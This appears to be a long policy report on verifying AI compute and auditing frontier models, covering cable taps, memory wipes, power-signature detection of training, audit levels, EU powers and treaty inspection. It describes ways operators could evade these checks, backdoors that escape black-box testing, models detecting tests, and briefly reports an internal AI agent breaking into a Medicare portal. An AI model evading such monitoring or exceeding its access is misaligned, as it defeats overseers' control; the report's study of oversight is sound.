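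If an American company makes the secure processor, Chinese officials will wonder what else it does, and American officials will have the same doubt about a Chinese one. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, advises researchers to stop trying, at least for now, to build AI chips that two rival states could both trust. It cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. The layout stayed the same, and the change would have been very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

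The draft's alternative is to monitor the cables without trusting the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for this part. A network tap on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world would hash all the traffic, and processors belonging to each side would check the hashes against one another. The auditor would receive only the hashes, but could later select some of them and require the operator to produce the original data for a compliance check in a protected facility.

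Both sides would still have to trust a few very simple parts. A fibre splitter, for example, is two strands of glass fused together so that the light in one also enters the other, with no circuits in which to hide anything.

The working draft puts the protected facility inside the operator's own data centre. It would hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator's side, one by the verifier's and one by a third party. Each set would re-run the selected work, and a result would leave the facility only if all the sets agreed.

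The draft sets targets for cost and installation time but has no results for either yet. The system should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and take weeks or months to install. For a site with 10,000 H100s, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, those limits would be about $31 million and $3.1 million, counting only the chips.

Network taps are ordinary products that stock exchanges and security teams already use. But the taps need a filter to remove hidden messages from the traffic, and nobody has built one in the fixed, tamper-resistant form that, according to the draft, a treaty would need. Training is also harder to tap than inference. A few hundred chips can serve customers through a modest connection, but a training run sends enormous amounts of data between thousands of chips, and engineers are still working out whether passive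 splitters can copy traffic at those speeds.

A chip might also do hidden work and keep the results in memory until the inspectors have gone. One remedy is to make the operator prove that the memory has been overwritten. The verifier sends a seed number, and the machine has to fill its memory with values calculated from that number. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A machine can reliably return the right values only if it has stored nearly all of them, which leaves little room for anything else.

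In 2026 the engineering firm Amodo Design tested memory wiping on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and on Nvidia H200 chips, samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. On the Raspberry Pi, the program overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory. Scaling up from the H200 tests, Amodo estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's much larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks. With the disks it could take over 24 hours, because a one-terabyte drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full. That would be too slow for a daily check, so the firm is looking at data centres that keep the disks away from the AI chips.

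### Power and bandwidth

Inspectors could get some evidence of whether chips are training a model or serving customers from a building's electricity use, without access to the computation. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate together at high power, pause to exchange results at lower power, and start again about once a second, so the building's electricity use rises and falls regularly. Serving customers does not produce this pattern because their requests arrive at irregular times.

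In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a program that uses a technique from sonar to follow this rhythm as it drifts. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, which could go on the cable supplying the whole site. On simulated data, it recognised at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, and wrongly reported training in 1 percent of cases where the site was running inference.

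A 1 percent error rate is too high because a day has 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine a whole day's readings to reduce the rate to 0.1 percent per run. A system that watched 1,000 sites would still produce about one false alarm a day that somebody would have to investigate.

Any check of this kind is less reliable when an operator disguises the work. In these simulations, the most effective disguise went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13 percent of runs, though in small-scale training it also required 93 to 267 percent more compute.

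The study used a mathematical model of a data centre, not measurements from a real one. Any other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gargiulo and Kulp that separated training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, using a current probe on a GPU's power cables. An inspector usually couldn't measure that close to the source of the signal.

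A power meter reveals no weights, data or conversations, so it is about as unintrusive as a check can be, but it also gives inspectors only crude information. It could help enforce a ban on training at a particular site. If the rule instead allowed training up to a cap, inspectors would still need to know how much of the training was for the same model.

Limits on bandwidth rely on the same difference between the two kinds of work, but they prevent training, while a meter only detects it. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. Cankaya and colleagues say that the usual packaging adds about 200 bytes to each token a model sends to a customer, so a slow connection of 10 megabytes a second could carry almost 50,000 tokens a second. Sending a full update for a model with 400 billion parameters, at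 one byte each, would take about 11 hours over the same connection, whereas standard training exchanges updates every second or so.

Inspectors would need physical access to set this up, but would not need to see any code. The limit would be less effective if developers got better at training with infrequent, heavily compressed updates. It would also block permitted training at the site, because it applies to all training alike.

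### Getting the same answer twice

Every scheme based on re-running relies on an honestly reported job giving the same result the second time, but on AI chips it often doesn't. A chip rounds off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many jobs the chip handles together. These small differences can grow over a long training run.

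According to the working draft, this is manageable. If the operator records the hardware, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and the number of requests in each batch, the verifier can reproduce the rounding exactly. Its author has done this for inference with Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, about a 400th the size of DeepSeek V4.

*OVIG* (2026) is more doubtful about re-running training exactly, which it calls difficult to deploy in systems optimised for speed. Its method accepts small differences between the original run and the re-run, and checks whether they look like those an honest run would produce. It compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights at each step. Any tolerance may let a false record pass, so the designers have to show that theirs is narrow enough.

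Other work aims to reduce the computation these checks need. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides a model into blocks of layers and hashes the numbers passing between them. A customer can then re-check a few layers over a few steps instead of the whole model. *ReplayAudit* groups training steps by sealed measurements taken during the run and re-runs a random selection from each group. *Training Witnesses* (2026) sets the goal of a record that an outsider could check with substantially less work than repeating the run, though the work would still grow in proportion to the run's length.

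More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on this field in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). But several of these systems are for customers who pay a company to train a model and want to know that it did the job properly. These customers worry that the company did too little work, while a treaty verifier worries that it did extra work and left it out of the record. Re-running the recorded steps won't reveal that extra work. The customers' tools could still become one part of a treaty system, alongside the accounting of chip-hours and the checks on memory and cables.

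### Can inspectors confirm that work is permitted without learning what it is?

In all the designs that re-run work, computers inside a protected facility process the operator's data, and the inspectors outside learn little more than a yes or a no. How well this protects privacy depends on what the rule requires.

| Rule | Question for the protected computers | What they have to process |
|---|---|---|
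| Training must stay below a cap | Do the re-run steps match the record, and is the total below the cap? | Training code, data and weights |
| Operators may run only approved models | Do the weights and outputs match an approved model? | Weights and a sample of requests |
| Nobody may use a model for forbidden purposes | Does this request serve a forbidden purpose? | Users' conversations, with a judgement about their meaning |

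The answer is probably yes for the first two rules. The computers compare numbers, and nobody needs to see the contents. Some information might still leak if the verifier's equipment were rigged. The working draft notes that a device could be made to cause faults, each of which could pass one bit of information to the outside, and it proposes an agreed limit on faults. With a limit of 100 a year, 100 bits could escape this way each year, while the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, at one byte each, contain 3.2 trillion bits. The weights would be safe, but a short secret such as an encryption key, which can be as short as 128 bits, might not be.

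Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the protected facility. With such a proof, an operator can convince a verifier that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The proofs take far more computing than the calculation itself. The working draft cites a system called zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself takes about

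2 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ operations

which the same chip could do in roughly a third of a second. The proof therefore costs over 2,000 times as much.

Sampling would greatly reduce the overhead. If the operator had to prove only one in a million passes, chosen at random, the proofs would add about 0.2 percent to its computing. An operator who falsified 3 million passes would have a 95 percent chance of being caught, and 3 million passes of this size amount to only 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, far below any proposed cap. The overhead may therefore already be acceptable for inference, if every hidden job has to appear somewhere as a false entry. The technical obstacles are more serious. These proofs work with whole numbers, and reproducing an AI chip's exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. Standard proof systems also hide the model's weights but reveal its architecture,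 which may be a trade secret.

The third rule is different because checking it depends on what a conversation means. A person or program has to read a conversation about viruses to decide whether it is helping a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. The working draft suggests putting AI inspectors inside the protected facility, and cites a system called Agentic Witnessing whose inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". That keeps the text away from foreign officials, but an AI still reads users' conversations to look for wrongdoing.

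The system would also make many mistakes, even at a low error rate. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day and the system examines one in 10,000. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it will flag about 100 harmless conversations every day. Somebody would have to investigate them, and would need more information than a yes or a no from the system.

The working draft also proposes that operators keep the original data, so that inspectors can re-examine old records with new software and for new purposes. There is a good technical reason for this, since a cheater cannot know what future software will detect. But a person's past use of a model could then be searched under rules adopted later, and the system's privacy would depend as much on who may change the software as on the hashes.

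### The adviser who stopped looking

thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thinks the hope for a private check is mistaken. The essay's author is an expert on the computing that training and inference require, and played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips. According to the essay, no known technique can pick out only the excessively risky uses of AI chips while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly all other uses. "Shavit hoped for such a mechanism, and so did I", it says, but after many months of searching the adviser concluded that there was probably none to find.

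The reason is that AI chips are general-purpose. A state can make sure that uranium goes only into power stations without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity. Chips have no similar point of control, because the same chips can run a hospital's software and later train a dangerous model. The adviser still supports some export controls and identity checks on customers.

This testimony carries weight because it comes from somebody who wanted the opposite answer, but one person's unsuccessful search cannot show that a technique is impossible. The claim is also about separating dangerous uses from ordinary ones, which is harder than what Shavit set out to do. A cap on training compute prohibits every run above a certain size, including harmless ones, so inspectors need to check only the size of a run and not whether its use is dangerous. The essay seems right about rules on what people may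 do with AI, but too pessimistic about simple rules on how much computing a training run may use.

Even under a simple cap, the system has to collect evidence about everybody's work in the data centres it covers, to show that none of it was forbidden training. The contents might stay secret, but a hospital would still be running its software in a building full of foreign equipment. Whether that counts as broad intrusion depends partly on judgement and partly on how many sites the treaty covers. If better algorithms made dangerous training possible with 100 chips, far more people would have to accept this monitoring.

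A full trial could settle much of the technical dispute about caps. It would need a cluster of several thousand chips of different types, training real models and serving real customers. One team would try to hide a forbidden run from the inspectors, and another would try to steal secrets through the inspectors' equipment. If honest jobs re-ran correctly, the checks slowed the cluster by only a few percent, and both teams failed repeatedly, rival states could probably verify a cap without learning much about each other's models. If honest operators kept failing the checks because of rounding differences, or if a team stole valuable research methods through the equipment, the adviser's doubts would apply to caps too.

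Rules about use would need a different kind of evidence, showing how often automated inspectors wrongly flag ordinary people and how often they miss the rare conversations they are meant to catch. Both rates would have to be low enough that humans seldom needed to open the records. Even then, a machine would still read a sample of what users write.

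## Auditing model weights and code

Checks on chips can show how much computation went into a training run, but not what the finished model can do or whether its developer keeps its safety promises. To learn that, an auditor has to examine the model, the code and records behind it, or the company itself. Each requires a different kind of access, and few outsiders have a legal right to any of them.

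### Four kinds of audit

| What the auditor examines | Access needed | What it can establish | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | An account or interface for sending requests | That a model can do something, or fails in a particular way | Rare failures and hidden abilities |
| Weights and internal activity | The model itself, with freedom to run and alter it | How easily safeguards break, and whether retraining brings out hidden abilities | Risks from filters, tools and the company's other models |
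| Code and records | Training code, data, logs and internal test results | How the developer made the model, and whether it left out bad results | Abilities that emerged in training |
| Safety processes | Staff, decision records and incident reports | Whether the company follows its own rules | Dangers that nobody at the company has noticed |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least test behaviour, because this gives concrete evidence about the system being audited. For example, if a model writes a working program for hacking into a bank during a test, the auditor has evidence that the model is capable of doing so.

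Failing to find a problem proves much less. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations. An auditor who runs 10,000 tests has a chance of only

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10 percent, of seeing it happen. A service with a billion conversations a day would see it 10,000 times daily.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on such tests. At the time, most publicly known outside audits of the leading private models were of this kind. They point out that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and this has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A developer who knows the tests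 can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, because they can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that its developer had trained it not to use, and can test the model separately from the filters around it.

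Code and records help explain what the auditor finds. They can show, for example, that test questions leaked into the training data, which would make a good score meaningless. Casper and colleagues recount that Google, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Google was right about checking what a model can do, since its abilities are in the weights, but code and records are much better evidence of what its developer tried to do.

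*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accurate audit of one model can still give a false impression of the company. An auditor who checked only OpenAI's public models could have assessed them all correctly and still missed the internal agent that broke into the Medicare portal. An auditor who examined OpenAI's safety processes might have asked why the company ran such agents with internet access and why it was slow to notify Australia.

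### Why reading the weights is not enough

An auditor who has the whole model cannot tell what it will do just by reading its weights, because they are not written instructions. Training adjusts all the weights together, and the effect of any one depends on the others and on the prompt. For example, a model may have learned to refuse requests about weapons, but the file contains no written rule to refuse them.

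Researchers can record a model's internal activity and look for patterns that correspond to ideas. They might find one that appears when the model detects that it is being tested, then suppress it and see whether the answers change. Casper and colleagues expect such tools to give stronger assurance about what a model has learned. However, finding one pattern linked to deception would not rule out others.

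A model's effects also depend on what people connect it to. The same weights could be fairly harmless in a chat window and dangerous in an agent that can run programs on other people's servers. Access to the weights therefore makes testing more powerful but doesn't replace it. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification describes the science of such testing as in its early stages, with AI capabilities in 2026 outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them.

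### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how far the auditor has to take the company's word:

| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with interface access to several versions of a model and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed models, or practices that differ from the documents |
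| 2 | Several months, with partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to all models and the authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion |
| 4 | Continuous, with several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that the designers had never thought of |

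The paper describes the cost estimates as very uncertain. In January 2026, it estimated that level 1 was already achievable, level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon. These forecasts may be optimistic. Some of the paper's dozens of contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or would benefit from more auditing.

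An auditor at the first two levels assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. A government may accept this assumption about companies it can fine or prosecute, but the United States and China would not accept it about each other. Brundage and colleagues say that checking an agreement between the two countries might require level 4, which they consider infeasible today.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

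A company could show auditors a safe model and sell a different one. The simplest protection is a hash of the weights, the kind of fingerprint that Shavit proposed for training records. If the company later changes even one weight, the fingerprint no longer matches. A computer that hashes a gigabyte a second would take about seven minutes to hash a model with 400 billion parameters at one byte each.

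It is harder to prove that the servers answering customers are running the file with that fingerprint. A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a processor, can help. It hides its contents from the machine's operator and signs a statement of which program and data it has loaded. An auditor could test the model inside an enclave, record the fingerprint, and require the company's servers to report the same one.

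Trials of enclaves have been small. Brundage and colleagues describe one in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested software from OpenMined in enclaves on Nvidia H100s. The auditor could keep its tests private and the developer its model, but it covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Enclaves could therefore satisfy a national regulator well before they satisfy a rival power.

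An auditor can also look for a statistical signature in the model's answers. For instance, the audited model might answer "yes" to a certain question 70 percent of the time and a substitute 60 percent of the time. By asking the question about 240 times, the auditor could tell them apart with a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. This costs very little, but a company that recognised the auditor's account could send those requests to the audited model, so the auditor would have to use ordinary customer accounts.

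The zero-knowledge proofs described in the previous section could also show, in spot checks, that an answer came from the weights with the agreed fingerprint. At zkLLM's speed, 300 checks on a 13-billion-parameter model would take

300 × 803 seconds ≈ 67 hours

on one A100. That many random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of catching a company that used another model for 1 percent of its answers. The largest models would need much more computing, and the rounding problem would remain.

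Even if the weights match, the company may have changed the service by relaxing a filter, rewriting the model's standing instructions or giving it a new tool. Auditors could fingerprint these settings too, but companies change them so often that the audited version might last only a few days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

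### The European Union's right to demand access

The European Union already has legal power to audit both weights and code. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers face fines for not responding or for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

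The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if that information is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code", and it can fine a developer that refuses.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what this access can involve. The Commission can request the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees, as long as it is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers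 in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent developers requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. One set of questions concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

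The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies that received the safety questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq reports that she confirmed they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The Commission asked for documents and explanations at this stage, so the requests do not show how a company would respond to a demand for its weights.

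These powers allow cross-border auditing without a global body, at least for developers that want to sell in Europe. European regulators have no right to enter a building in California or Hangzhou, but they can threaten developers there with the loss of European customers.

### American audits and voluntary promises

American states have weaker arrangements. Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited. California has created a registry of AI auditors, which can help customers find a qualified one, but a developer with something to hide can go without an audit.

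In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see internal models and watch decisions being made, whereas periodic auditors mostly see what remains in the records. This could come close to level 3, but only if the evaluators could examine anything they wanted and did not depend on the company for their pay. Unless a law requires this access, the company can also withdraw it.

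Later that month, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the findings and ensures the company fixes any problems.

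The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments, notes that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt these layers. It argues that government lawyers would strike both words from an investment agreement because nobody could prove a breach. The companies do say that they "will" meet regularly to set standards. The article contrasts the accord with the committee's own agreements, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

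The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who is qualified to audit or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, and limit the assessment to the areas where it expects to do well. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but her objection is sound because two companies could claim to have followed the accord after audits of very different quality.

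Legal force would not solve this by itself. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts had been professionally audited before the companies collapsed. They blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients, and the market for auditing leading AI developers would also have few clients. At levels 3 and 4, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

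### Trade agreements and source code

Some trade agreements restrict governments' ability to demand source code. Their drafters wanted to stop countries from forcing foreign companies to hand over trade secrets in exchange for market access. The same clauses can affect safety audits.

Under Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government may not require access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by someone from another member country. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. However, a regulator or court may require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

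Canada could therefore probably demand OpenAI's code while investigating a particular incident. Its legal case would be weaker if it required every American developer to submit code before selling a model in Canada. The exception also refers to making the code available to the regulatory body, so a company might object if Canada wanted to pass it to a private auditor or a foreign government.

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among countries that include Japan, Canada, Australia, Malaysia and the United Kingdom, contains a similar ban. It applies only to mass-market software and products containing it, and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Companies may still agree to share code in commercial contracts, and governments may require changes to code so that software complies with their laws. Unlike the USMCA, the article has no specific exception for regulatory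 investigations, so a government that wanted the code of a popular chatbot might have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, such as those for protecting life or national security.

Neither clause mentions model weights. A regulator could argue that weights are not source code, because people write code and training produces weights. A developer could reply that running a model carries out an algorithm, and that the USMCA protects algorithms too. The regulator seems to have the better argument, since the USMCA covers only algorithms "expressed in that source code", but the clauses predate today's large models and their wording does not settle the question.

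The clauses are a smaller obstacle to auditing the leading developers than they first appear. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the CPTPP, so the agreement generally does not protect OpenAI's or Alibaba's software unless a subsidiary in a member country owns it. The USMCA protects OpenAI in Canada and Mexico but not in Europe or Japan. The EU belongs to neither agreement, so they do not limit the Commission's powers under Article 92. The clauses also do not stop a government from auditing its own country's companies.

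In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause of this kind in e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave more room for domestic regulation. The text negotiators published in July 2024 has no such clause. The USMCA clause remained in place and was due for review with the rest of the agreement in July 2026. Governments that want AI audits could amend such clauses to name weights explicitly and allow routine safety inspections by approved auditors.

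Export controls could be harder to get around. Brundage and colleagues note that these controls may restrict foreign nationals' access to certain information. Miotti recounts that the US government has already used them to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. If it did so again during a European evaluation, the EU might fine the developer for refusing access, while the US might penalise it for complying.

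### The security cost

Every audit that gives outsiders access to weights creates another opportunity for theft. Suppose 30 countries each insist on their own copy of a model, and each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 26 percent. With one shared copy it would be 1 percent. Since nobody can recall leaked weights, a badly designed system of safety audits could end up spreading the dangerous models it was meant to control.

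But auditors don't necessarily need their own copies. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. Companies can also have auditors work on monitored computers in a secure room, as companies preparing a merger do when they share secrets. The extra risk would then come from a few more people using systems that the developer's staff already use. Those systems may already be insecure. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

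Protecting the auditor's work can conflict with protecting the model. Under the European regulation, the Commission may require a developer to switch off logs of what evaluators do if this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops the developer from learning the test questions, but the logs could help to trace a theft of the model. An independent party could keep the logs instead and unseal them only if there were evidence of a leak.

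Open-weight models don't have this drawback. Any government can download Qwen or DeepSeek and examine the weights without the Chinese government's permission. It would still need the developer's cooperation to see the training data, internal test results and unreleased models.

### One audit for many countries

A shared audit would cost less and give fewer people access. If 30 governments each commissioned a level 2 audit at $1 million, the total cost would be at least $30 million, and the developer's staff would have to answer much the same questions 30 times. One thorough audit could cost several times as much as any of these and still be far cheaper than all 30 together.

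The main disadvantage of a single shared audit is that a mistake would affect everyone who relied on it. Separate auditors may notice different things, and one country's auditor may be less dependent on the developer than another's. But the number of audits is a poor measure of safety, because 30 audits that used the same public tests would tend to miss the same problems, and two teams with different methods might well find more.

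Governments also want to know different things. The EU asks about copyright in training data, while a defence ministry may want to know whether a model would help an enemy. An audit could settle shared factual questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it claims, and leave each government to decide how much risk to accept.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, offers a partial model. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools and explains that it compares what states declare with its own inspections and other sources, such as news reports and trade data, without relying on any one of them. Krawec thinks AI developers could soon begin to report voluntarily on their outside audits, because this would not require a new institution. She rates compulsory inventories of data-centre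 hardware as much less feasible, because they would require a central body with the power to demand them.

Allied governments could therefore start by agreeing on who may audit and what an audit report must contain, then accept one another's reports. This would be more limited than certifying a whole country's oversight, which the next section discusses. A government that doubted a report could ask to repeat part of the audit in the same secure room, without getting its own copy of the model.

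Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept an auditor chosen by the other. They could still share an audit if each sent its own experts to examine the same model on equipment that both had checked. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect that level 4 may require representatives of several countries, some with security clearances. The American and Chinese experts would each report to their own government, so neither side would have to trust the other's conclusions. Both sides would still have to trust the equipment, and a company would have to let a rival power's experts study its most valuable product.

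## Whether oversight can work without worldwide coverage

International controls can work even with gaps in their coverage. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm this. The only other countries that have them today are the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. A gap defeats a system only if somebody outside it can do what the system is meant to prevent. Anyone who says that AI oversight requires global auditing therefore has to show that smaller arrangements would fail.

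The main alternatives to worldwide coverage are a deal between the United States and China, trade penalties for countries that regulate AI poorly, cooperation among many smaller bodies, threats of sabotage, and better defences against harm from AI. Arms control offers the most evidence about how a deal between the United States and China might work.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so foreign inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven.

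Neither government could have calculated its number of visits from seismology alone. Suppose the instruments record 100 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who choose sites at random have about a 14 percent chance of finding at least one test site in three visits, and about 31 percent in seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk of cheating to accept. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, calls both governments' numbers political judgements.

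The talks on a full ban failed. The treaty that the two countries signed with Britain later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors, and both superpowers continued them for nearly three decades. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Even so, the treaty ended most of the tests that spread radioactive fallout around the world. An AI treaty on the same pattern might cover very large training runs and leave out research into better algorithms.

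Such treaties seem to last when they suit the main parties. Cameron (2020) argues that the 1963 treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the missile limits of 1972 were largely the superpowers' response to anxieties they shared. States are less willing to give up something that wins wars. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, notes that the ban on blinding lasers has worked well, while attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed. Advanced AI looks similarly hard to limit, because governments expect so much from it.

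### An inspectorate for AI

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examine 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. For example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

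Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. A treaty with two members has only one pair of countries to arrange inspections between, but a treaty with 20 has 190. An institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The 47 percent figure measures how often negotiators chose such inspectors, not how often the inspectors caught violations.

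The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so an AI inspectorate covering them would have about as many sites as the IAEA or fewer. If it covered every site above 0.1 megawatts, it would have roughly 8 to 23 times as many.

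Occasional visits would not be enough, even at the large sites. The IAEA's figures come to about 2.3 activities per facility each year. If each were a visit at a random time, there would be less than a one-in-five chance of a visit during a 29-day training run. Visits to declared sites can also miss what happens elsewhere. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material but missed a secret weapons programme.

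Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. A "Global AI Monitoring Network" would combine data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use with information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or a request from a member state.

Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically. The researchers don't want the system to depend on accusations, because states have avoided demanding formal "challenge" inspections of a suspected violator with a powerful ally. But members would have to agree on how large an anomaly triggers a visit. A low threshold would send inspectors to many innocent sites and a high one would let some violations pass, so governments could repeat their 1963 argument when setting the threshold in the software.

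Recruiting would be difficult too. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring 100 engineers at the bottom of that range would cost $50 million a year, about the price of 1,600 H100s in 2025. Governments could easily afford this, but they might be reluctant to pay inspectors more than ministers. Keeping the rules current may be harder. The chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months.

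### Chips and uranium

Many proposals for AI treaties treat chips as a modern equivalent of uranium. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that securing uranium let states limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and that AI chips now have similar strategic importance. They want governments to know where high-end chips are and to keep them from terrorist groups and small pariah states.

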